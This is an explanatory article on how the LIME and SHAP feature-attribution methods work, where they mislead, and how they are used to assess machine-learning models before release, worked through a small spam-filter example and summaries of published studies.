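# SHAP, LIME and feature attribution: how they work, where they mislead, and their use in evaluating models before release

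## Feature attributions and the questions they are asked before release

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score. If a model predicts a 30% chance of default from a loan application, the attribution scores income, age, existing debt and every other entry for its share in that prediction. Roughly, a positive score means the entry raised the prediction, and a negative score means it lowered it. The definition of "share" differs between methods, which causes many of the disagreements about these scores.

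The best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published a year later. For deep neural networks, gradient-based methods compute scores from the network's derivatives. Financial firms already use such tools routinely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that, of those using AI, 81% used some method of explanation, 72% ranked features by importance and 64% used Shapley explanations. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they had only a partial understanding of the technology.

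These scores can be used in pre-release assessment, the checks that a developer, buyer or auditor makes on a finished model before it goes into use. Ribeiro and colleagues intended this use from the start. They distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed, and propose explanations to help with both.

### The model, the target and the scores

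Feature attribution treats a trained model as a function *f* that takes an input *x* with *d* features and returns one real number, *f*(*x*). In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) place no condition on how the function works inside, so it may be a deep network, a collection of decision trees or anything else. A local attribution is a list of *d* scores, φ₁ to φ_d, one for each feature of a particular input.

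Most classifiers return several numbers, so the assessor first has to choose which one to explain, called the target. For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Ribeiro and colleagues explained each class separately and obtained three different sets of highlighted patches. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. The assessor also has to choose between explaining a class's probability and explaining the raw score that the network converts into that probability. The conversion is not linear, so attributions for one do not directly apply to the other.

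Evaluators also have to choose which features to score. A network processes an image as an array of pixel values, which people can't easily interpret, so LIME scores "super-pixels", contiguous patches of similar pixels. In text, the features can be words or tokens, the fragments into which a language model splits its input. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of text-based decision models, scores whole words, partly because a tokenizer may split a blood pressure reading such as 68/40 into several pieces. The audit also needs a method for removing a word. Deleting it keeps the text natural, while replacing it with a mask symbol keeps every other word in position but gives the model a symbol that was absent from its pre-training data.

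A score measures a departure from a baseline, *x*′, which stands for "no information". Sarpong and Commey list several common choices of baseline, including an input of zeros, the population average, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. The value function defines the model's output when only some of the features are known. Some methods, including SHAP, guarantee completeness, which means that the scores add up to the whole change in the prediction from the baseline.

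$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the baseline is a collection of inputs, the average prediction over the collection replaces *f*(*x*′). Many other methods, including the plain gradient, do not have this guarantee.

### A spam filter with three words

A small model shows why these choices matter. Suppose a spam filter scores messages on three words. It adds 10 points for "free", 20 for "winner", another 30 if both occur, and nothing for "hello". The baseline is an empty message.

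| Words in the message | Spam score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "hello" | 0 |
| "free" | 10 |
| "winner" | 20 |
| "free" and "winner" | 60 |
| "hello", "free" and "winner" | 60 |

The message with all three words scores 60. Deleting "free" lowers the score by 40 points, to 20, but adding "free" to an empty message raises it by only 10. Both calculations are correct, because "free" adds 40 points when "winner" is present and 10 when it is not. Asking how much "free" contributed is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether "winner" is present.

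The same happens with "winner", which is worth 50 points next to "free" and 20 without it. Scoring each word by deletion gives a total of 40 + 50 = 90, which is more than the message scored. Scoring each word on its own gives 10 + 20 = 30, which is too little. Each total is off by the 30-point bonus, which deletion counts twice and scoring each word on its own leaves out. Scores that satisfy completeness must divide the bonus between the words, but the filter's formula contains no rule for doing so. LIME divides it by fitting a simple model to the filter's scores for variations of the message, and SHAP by averaging each word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added. "Hello" doesn't raise this problem, because adding or removing it never changes the score.

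The filter's entire workings fit in one sentence, so none of this comes from complexity or secrecy. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They also distinguish attribution from cause and effect in the world. The 40 points are a fact about the filter and are not evidence that people who write "free" tend to send spam.

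### Readable models, and explanations that look right

The spam filter needs no attribution method because it is readable by design. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model after training without changing it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for serious decisions instead. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well, at least when the data are tables of meaningful variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

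The case for inherently interpretable models is harder to make for images and free text, and Rudin grants that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision. There is some work on readable language models, such as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs checking. Researchers had thought attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh words against each other, were inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on this. In any case, an assessor who receives a finished black box cannot redesign it and must use post-hoc methods or direct tests.

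The explanation then has to match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. One that credited all 60 points of the spam message to "winner" would convince most people, but it would be wrong about the filter. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. In Rudin's account of how such an explanation could arise, a black box uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box, could therefore reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race. The judge would then read that race decided the case, although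 the black box never used it.

People cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by inspection, since anyone who could already tell what the model depends on would not need the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore turns faithfulness into two conditions that can be checked. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input. The interventions must also produce inputs of a kind the model was trained to handle, a condition that an unfamiliar mask symbol can violate. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

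All the scores so far are local, meaning each concerns one input. Global scores summarise many predictions and can differ a good deal from local ones. In a mailbox where "winner" hardly ever appears, deleting "free" lowers the model's output by 10 points in nearly every message that contains it, so the average over the mailbox would be close to 10, compared with 40 for the message in the example. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter globally but not for a particular input, and vice versa.

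### What an assessor wants to know

Someone who has to decide whether a model is fit for release comes with questions about its behaviour, and the scores are of use only if they help with those. Four come up repeatedly:

- Does the model use a feature that it should not use?
- Would changing a feature change the output?
- Which of two equally accurate models is safer?
- What can the organisation tell a person whom a decision affects?

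Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give the example of an X-ray model that may be predicting disease from a watermark on the image, a feature it should not use. The watermark is a spurious feature because it correlates with disease in the training data but will not when the model is in use. To test whether a model relies on such a feature, they ask whether the output changes at all when the feature is varied slightly and the rest of the input is kept fixed.

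A rejected borrower may want to know whether a better credit score would help. The answer depends on whether the predicted risk of default changes as the score goes up, and in which direction. Researchers call advice about such changes algorithmic recourse. Liu and colleagues asked a similar question about clinical trials, in a study that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss. They wanted to know whether dropping an entry requirement for a trial would alter the measured benefit to patients, and they took Shapley values near zero as a sign that it would not.

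Assessors compare models because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call such a collection of models a Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different answers for the same input, from decision-basis multiplicity, where they give the same answer using different features. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes an example from cancer research, in which different types of classifier reached similar accuracy on a large public collection of tumour data but ranked substantially different genes at the top. An assessor might well prefer the model whose top-ranked genes have a known role in the disease, provided that the ranking is faithful to the model.

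Predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different predictions, can leave the people affected with a grievance. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a model that denies a loan which an equally accurate model would have approved. The applicant may reasonably ask why the lender used this model instead of the other. Feature attributions for the lender's model do not answer that question, and can at most describe how that model reached its decision.

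### Why a good test result leaves the questions open

The standard check on a model is a held-out test. The developer sets aside a random part of the data, trains the model on the rest and counts how often it is right on the part set aside. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good result indicates what average performance to expect on future data from the same source. The test does not show how the model will perform on data from elsewhere or why it makes any single prediction.

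A misleading dataset can produce an excellent score, so choosing a model by its held-out accuracy can mean releasing the worse one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in a well-known newsgroup archive, and it was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. One word it relied on was "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. When they removed many such features and retrained the classifier, held-out accuracy fell to 88.6%. But on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the retrained classifier was right 69.0% of the time, while the original managed 57.3%, not far above guessing.

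In that archive the misleading words did predict the answer, so a model scored better on the test by using them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call underspecification. The training data do not determine which features a model should rely on, so the choice depends on an arbitrary detail such as the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting weights. They trained 100 versions of a model based on the language model BERT to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, changing only the seed. Accuracy ranged from 0.960 to 0.965. They then measured how far each version relied on gender stereotypes about professions by correlating its preferences with the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Although the versions had nearly the same accuracy, this difference would presumably matter to an employer using one to screen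 CVs.

A medical experiment in the same paper gave a similar result. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, again identical except for the seed, varied more in performance on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the models gave nearly equally reliable probabilities on images from the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. The test on the unfamiliar camera used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical comparison indicated that the smaller sample did not easily explain the greater variation.

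Averages also hide disagreement between models over individual cases. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained a common image classifier 50 times, accuracy barely varied from about 76%, yet pairs of the resulting models disagreed on an average of 16% of ordinary test images. If the images were loan applications, the results for a sizeable group of applicants would depend on the random seed used in training.

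D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests: measuring performance separately for each subgroup, testing on data from a different source, or changing one detail of an input and checking the output. These tests are direct and often take little effort, but somebody has to choose the subgroup, source or detail beforehand. The case for attributions is strongest for faults that nobody anticipated. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. Few assessors would plan a test for that, and the raw data and predictions give little sign of it, but a faithful list of attribution scores would show the identification number by name.

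## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution scores. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, but it may have to query the model thousands of times. The surrogate only has to approximate the model near the chosen input. A function that is too complicated for a straight line to approximate everywhere can still be nearly straight over a short stretch.

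### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input *x* as the solution of a minimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the black box and *G* is the set of allowed surrogates *g*, usually linear models. The function π_x gives each altered copy a weight according to its closeness to *x*. The loss 𝓛 is the surrogate's error in imitating *f* on the weighted copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates the penalty is zero up to a chosen number of features, *K*, and infinite beyond it, so the explanation never has more than *K* scores. In practice the procedure has six steps:

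1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or super-pixels, and describe each copy by a list *z*′ with a 1 for every part present and a 0 for every part absent.
2. Draw *N* copies with random parts missing. Missing words are deleted text, and missing super-pixels become grey patches.
3. Query the model to get *f*(*z*) for every copy *z*.
4. Weight each copy by π_x(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
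5. Select *K* parts with Lasso, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
6. Fit a linear model to those *K* parts by least squares, which minimises the sum of π_x(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² over all copies.

LIME uses lasso to approximate the best set of *K* parts, because finding it exactly is intractable. For tables, the standard software divides each numerical column into four ranges, and a part counts as present if the copy's value falls in the same range as the original's. Querying the model takes most of the computing time. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from the Inception image network.

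### The spam filter under LIME

The three-word spam message has only eight possible copies, so we can use all of them instead of sampling at random. Suppose each removed word halves a copy's weight, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2 if *D* is the ordinary Euclidean distance. With *K* = 3, the surrogate can use all three words, so we don't need Lasso to select any. The best-fitting surrogate is −13.3, plus 30 if the copy contains "free", 40 if it contains "winner" and 0 if it contains "hello".

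| Words kept | Weight | Filter's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hello", "free", "winner" | 1 | 60 | 56.7 |
| "free", "winner" | 1/2 | 60 | 56.7 |
| "hello", "winner" | 1/2 | 20 | 26.7 |
| "hello", "free" | 1/2 | 10 | 16.7 |
| "winner" | 1/4 | 20 | 26.7 |
| "free" | 1/4 | 10 | 16.7 |
| "hello" | 1/4 | 0 | −13.3 |
| none | 1/8 | 0 | −13.3 |

The 30 points for "free" are a weighted average. "Free" adds 40 points in copies with "winner" and 10 in copies without it. Copies with "winner" carry two thirds of the total weight, so the score for "free" is ⅔ × 40 + ⅓ × 10 = 30. The same calculation for "winner" gives ⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 20 = 40.

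If all eight copies count equally, the averages become half-and-half, so "free" scores 25 and "winner" 35. As the weighting narrows, the scores approach 40 and 50, the values found by deleting each word from the full message. The differences come entirely from σ, because the filter stays the same.

The surrogate gives the original message 56.7 points, or 52.5 with equal weights, but the true score is 60. A linear model cannot reproduce a bonus that depends on two words together, so the fit spreads the error over all the copies. Narrowing the weighting around the original message closes the gap, but the two words' scores then total 90 and the surrogate gives an empty message −30. LIME's scores therefore lack completeness in general, though one choice of weights turns the same regression into SHAP.

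### Choosing explanations to represent the whole model

An assessor who wants to judge a model, as opposed to one prediction, can read only a limited number of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues call this number the budget, *B*, and propose a method named submodular pick for spending it. The method starts by explaining every input in a collection and arranging the absolute scores in a table *W*, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. For text, the importance of feature *j* is the square root of its column total:

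$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. Submodular pick adds explanations one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises coverage most. An explanation that only repeats features already covered adds nothing, so the assessor sees a varied selection. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of the best coverage possible with *B* explanations.

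Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on choosing between equally accurate models. They added ten artificial features that predicted the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests with validation accuracy within 0.1% of each other and test accuracy at least 5% apart. A simulated user, who distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations, picked the better forest more often with submodular pick than with randomly chosen explanations, especially when there were only a few to read. Their experiments with people gave similar results. But the simulated user recognised every bad feature, which a real assessor may not. A fault that affects only a handful of inputs also adds little to coverage, so a small budget can miss it. For images, the method also needs a way to compare super-pixels across photographs, because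 a super-pixel in one has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem open.

### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, know of no principled way to choose the kernel width. In one of their documents, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, so a modest reduction could reverse the sign of the word's score.

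A bad width can also hide a feature altogether. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied a version of LIME for tables to the function 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, with eight other features that had no effect. They proved that for linear functions, each feature's average score is proportional to the function's slope for that feature, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. LIME gave the eight irrelevant features scores of about zero. With a width of 1, *x*₁ scored about 11.4 and *x*₂ about −4.1, although they matter equally. With a width of 0.53, *x*₂ scored zero.

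Wide neighbourhoods tend to bring in features that matter elsewhere. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data in which three features divided the inputs into six regions, and a different set of known features decided the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In three regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions and largely missed the ones that decided the label. When they sampled copies of one of these points from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide, LIME selected the right features. The test assumes that the forest had learned the true rule, and the result from the narrower neighbourhood suggests that it had, at least in that region.

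Very narrow weighting also fails because the standard software adds a small penalty on large coefficients. The penalty is harmless as long as the copies carry reasonable weight, but at the software's default width for images, 0.25, each missing part multiplies a copy's weight by about one ten-millionth. In the spam example, the penalty would then outweigh every altered copy, and both words would score almost zero. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyzes an image with 20 patches. A copy with half its patches missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and only about two random copies in 100,000 have fewer than two patches missing. In its tests on real photographs, the surrogate at this width was nearly constant and explained almost none of the variation in the model's output.

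### Which parts to score

A surrogate can only score the parts of the input it is given. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain the prediction.

For tables, the equivalent choice is the number of ranges each column is divided into. In an experiment from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), using five ranges instead of four moved all ten scores close to zero, although the linear model and the input were the same. This can happen when a value lies in the middle range, because the score compares predictions inside that range with predictions outside it, where the effects of higher and lower values cancel out.

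Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured the effect on scanned pages. They trained a network to sort scans into 16 types, then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms with the page divided in several ways. They repeated each explanation with new random copies and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order every time. The average was 0.43 for Quickshift and 0.79 for SLIC, two standard algorithms for making super-pixels. It rose to 0.93 when the parts were the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. A four-by-four grid reached 0.98, so part of the gain probably comes from having fewer parts to score. When the top-ranked parts were restored to a blank page, the prediction came back sooner with the text boxes than with the grid.

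How the page was divided also determined whether LIME exposed a known fault. Many pages in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal the document type, and classifiers learn to use them. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, it ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and about 39th on average on the other ten. Because the comparison covers only pages where text boxes had found the code, it doesn't show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss. Still, an assessor using SLIC would probably have missed a spurious feature on two thirds of those 15 pages.

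### Where a straight line does not fit

LIME does well on simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that if LIME draws enough copies, then for small decision trees based on the presence of words, it gives large scores to the words in the tree and small scores to the rest.

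LIME can mislead when the model curves sharply near the input or when parts of the input interact strongly. Suppose a filter flags messages that contain exactly one of the words "free" and "winner". If LIME weights all the altered messages equally, it gives both words a score of zero, because each raises the output as often as it lowers it. A reader would conclude that neither word matters, even though the filter's output depends only on those two words.

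Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist in such cases, and suggest showing the user how well the surrogate fits. The usual measure is *R*², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. It is 0 for the exactly-one filter and 0.93 for the original spam filter with halving weights. In the document study by Telnoff and colleagues, it averaged 0.56 with text boxes and 0.22 with SLIC, so even with text boxes the surrogates missed nearly half of the variation on the altered pages. A surrogate that fits well can still mislead, because the copies may be inputs that the model would never receive in use.

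### Different explanations from different runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to recognise malignant tumours from 30 measurements. They explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 copies and selecting five features per run, and only three features appeared consistently. They also explained a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features (24 hourly readings of 25 variables). For two patients, they compared the top features over 20 runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The index ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, and even the top-ranked feature usually changed from one run to the next.

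Tan and colleagues found that the weights were a main cause of LIME's instability on images, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected them to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. Tan's team explained predictions for 100 photographs, using ten random seeds for each. At the default width, the lists of the top 20 patches had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, so two runs shared roughly 11 of their 20 patches. Removing the weights made the lists more stable.

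Other experiments have found LIME fairly consistent. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images ranked the ten strongest patches in much the same order, with an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is probably easier, because it includes only patches with large average scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk scores and used LIME to explain two high-risk cases 50 times each. LIME kept selecting the same features, including race and age. The researchers took this as a sign that COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features, but the explanations apply only to the imitation, which is the problem Rudin warned of.

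### Remedies, and how LIME compares with SHAP

The simplest remedy is to draw more copies, but it is hard to know beforehand how many are enough. Zhou and colleagues build a statistical test into the selection step. Each time Lasso is about to add a feature, their method checks whether that feature's lead over the runner-up is large enough to persist in a fresh sample. If not, the method estimates how many copies it needs, draws them and starts again, up to a fixed limit. On the sepsis network this raised the Jaccard index to between 0.78 and 1.0, with a limit of 100,000 copies instead of LIME's fixed 1,000.

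Tan and colleagues avoid wasting copies by drawing more of them close to the original and then counting them all equally. In the spam example, keeping each word with probability ⅔ gives the same scores of 30 and 40 as the halving weights. On photographs, the method gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies. Because it reaches the same answer as LIME, only with fewer copies, the user still has to choose the width.

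Some methods replace the random copies with real training examples near the input. This makes every run identical, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate may fit badly where training examples are scarce. *ITL-LIME* (2025), which adds examples from a related dataset, compares several remedies. In one of its tests, the Jaccard index was 0.79 for standard LIME, 0.97 for the method of Zhou and colleagues, and 1 for ITL-LIME.

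SHAP usually gives more repeatable rankings than LIME. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran both methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets, with the same number of samples. They counted how many of the top features kept clearly separate scores across runs. Depending on the dataset and the type of model, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of the inputs. Conti and colleagues caution that a method could get a perfect result by returning the same wrong scores every time, so their measure cannot show which method is more faithful.

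LIME's stability also depends on the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) computed a stability index for four types of tree-based model on business data, and LIME scored lower than SHAP in every comparison. On a German credit dataset, LIME's index was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, another method that combines decision trees. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) likewise found that LIME's stability varied strongly with the type of classifier, while SHAP's was more consistent. An assessor therefore cannot reuse a stability figure from another model and has to repeat the explanation on the one under review.

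## SHAP: dividing a prediction by Shapley values

LIME users must choose a kernel width, and the scores for "free" and "winner" change with it. SHAP replaces that choice with a fixed rule for dividing the effects that features produce together. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the features are the members, and the winnings are the change in the prediction from the baseline.

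### Averaging over every order

Suppose we remove all the words from a message and add them back one at a time. Each word gets credit for how much the spam filter's score changes when it is added. That credit depends on the order in which the words are added, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

| Order of appearance | "hello" | "free" | "winner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hello", "free", "winner" | 0 | 10 | 50 |
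| "hello", "winner", "free" | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| "free", "hello", "winner" | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| "free", "winner", "hello" | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| "winner", "hello", "free" | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| "winner", "free", "hello" | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 0 | 25 | 35 |

"Free" comes before "winner" in half the orders and after it in the other half, so its score is (10 + 40)/2 = 25. The score for "winner" is (20 + 50)/2 = 35. Every row adds up to 60, so the averages do too, which is why SHAP has completeness.

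For a model with *d* features, let *N* be the set of all features, *S* a set of features already revealed, and *v*(*S*) the value function. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding feature *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all *d*! orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For "free", the fraction is 1/3 when no word comes before it, 1/3 when both other words do, and 1/6 for each of the two cases where only one does.

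SHAP splits the 30-point bonus evenly, adding 15 points to the 10 that "free" earns alone and 15 to the 20 that "winner" earns alone. The resulting scores don't show that there was a bonus, because a filter that added 25 points for "free" and 35 for "winner", with no bonus, would get the same SHAP scores for this message. But deleting "free" would lower that filter's output by 25 points, compared with 40 for the original.

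LIME also gave 25 and 35 when it weighted all eight copies equally. The two methods agree here only because the bonus involves two words. If the bonus required three words, SHAP would give each word a third of it, while equally weighted LIME would give each a quarter and leave the last quarter unassigned.

### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justify the Shapley values by the properties they have. They consider every method that explains a prediction as a sum, with a starting value φ₀ plus one score for each feature present. LIME belongs to this class, and so do five other methods that they examine. They ask for three properties:

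- Local accuracy: this is another name for completeness, with φ₀ as the baseline prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whichever other features are present, then its score does not fall.

Consistency is the least obvious of the three. Suppose a method gave the whole bonus to whichever word adds more on its own. In the original filter, "winner" would score 50 and "free" 10, which adds up correctly. If the developer then raises the points that "free" adds on its own from 10 to 25, "winner" still adds 20 points alone and 50 next to "free", but the bonus now goes to "free", so the score for "winner" drops from 50 to 20. An assessor comparing the two versions would wrongly conclude that the new one relies less on "winner", even though its Shapley value is 35 in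 both.

Building on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores in this class with all three properties. Any other method in the class must therefore sometimes break local accuracy or consistency. LIME's surrogate broke local accuracy when it gave the spam message 56.7 points instead of 60.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only once someone has chosen the value function. Suppose words not yet revealed are filled in from a baseline collection of messages, half of them empty and half containing only "free". The average baseline score is then 5, "free" scores 12.5 and "winner" scores 42.5. These scores satisfy the three properties, just as 25 and 35 do. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Lundberg and Lee define it as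 the average prediction given the known features, but most of their approximations treat the features as independent, which gives different scores when features are correlated.

It is also debatable whether these properties make the best explanations. Lundberg and Lee tested this by asking people to explain simple models. One model gave a sickness score of 5 to a patient with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 to a patient with both. Their explanations agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME. However, a reviewer of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) for the machine-learning conference NIPS called SHAP's superiority "contentious" and thought the examples favoured it. The reviewer described part of an image network that outputs zero because the picture does not match its pattern. A person might give every pixel a score of zero, but SHAP could give positive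 scores to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest.

Agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it does not make the explanation useful for every purpose. For the patient with both symptoms, fever and cough each have a Shapley value of 1. Adding a cough to a fever lowers the sickness score from 5 to 2, but a reader could take the cough's positive value to mean that it raised the score.

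### Computing the scores for any model

Exact calculation requires the value function for all 2^*d* subsets of the *d* features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and 30 have more than a billion. If the baseline is a collection of rows, each subset requires one model query per row. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained 9,000 credit-risk predictions from a model with ten features, using 1,024 subsets and 100 background rows. This took about 920 million model evaluations and roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor.

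Permutation sampling avoids most of this work by drawing orders at random and averaging the credits, as if we had only some rows of the table above. Each order gives every feature one credit. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average. Their typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*). A single random order credits "free" with either 10 or 40 points, so it is always off by 15. With 100 orders the typical error is 1.5 points, and reducing it to 0.15 takes 10,000 orders.

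Kernel SHAP obtains the Shapley values from the same kind of regression as LIME. Lundberg and Lee drop the penalty for complexity and replace LIME's weights with

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the subsets of the same size as *S*. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on the baseline and on the original input. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights fall steadily as more parts go missing, but Kernel SHAP gives high weights to nearly empty inputs as well as nearly complete ones.

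In the spam example, the six messages between empty and complete each have weight 1/3, and the three scores must add up to 60. Under that constraint, the regression minimizes squared error by setting the score for "free" to 25, the midpoint between its credit when it comes before "winner" (10) and after it (40). The same reasoning gives 35 for "winner" and 0 for "hello".

Kernel SHAP is exact when it includes every subset of features. Lundberg and Lee discovered while writing their paper that economists already knew an equivalent result, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out the mathematics in detail. For larger models, Kernel SHAP fits the surrogate to a random sample of subsets, which introduces sampling error. *Shapley Values* (2025), an analysis of sampled Kernel SHAP, shows that this error disappears if the features do not interact and the sampled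 subsets are varied enough to determine the scores.

Lundberg and Lee gave no advice on how many subsets to draw, which the NIPS reviewer criticised. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) studied the question by explaining one census-income prediction 250 times. Almost all the error came from random variation between runs rather than bias. They also derived a provably unbiased version of Kernel SHAP whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of subsets, so quadrupling the subsets halves the typical error. But the original version varied less in their experiments, and they recommend it. Their software estimates the remaining uncertainty as it runs and can stop once that uncertainty is small enough.

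### Shortcuts for trees and neural networks

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values without sampling for models made of decision trees. If the feature tested at a branch is known, the algorithm follows the branch that the input takes. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once, rather than once for every subset of known features, and tracks the proportion of subsets that reach each leaf. It records these proportions separately for each subset size because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. A feature's score for a collection of trees is the sum of its scores for the individual trees.

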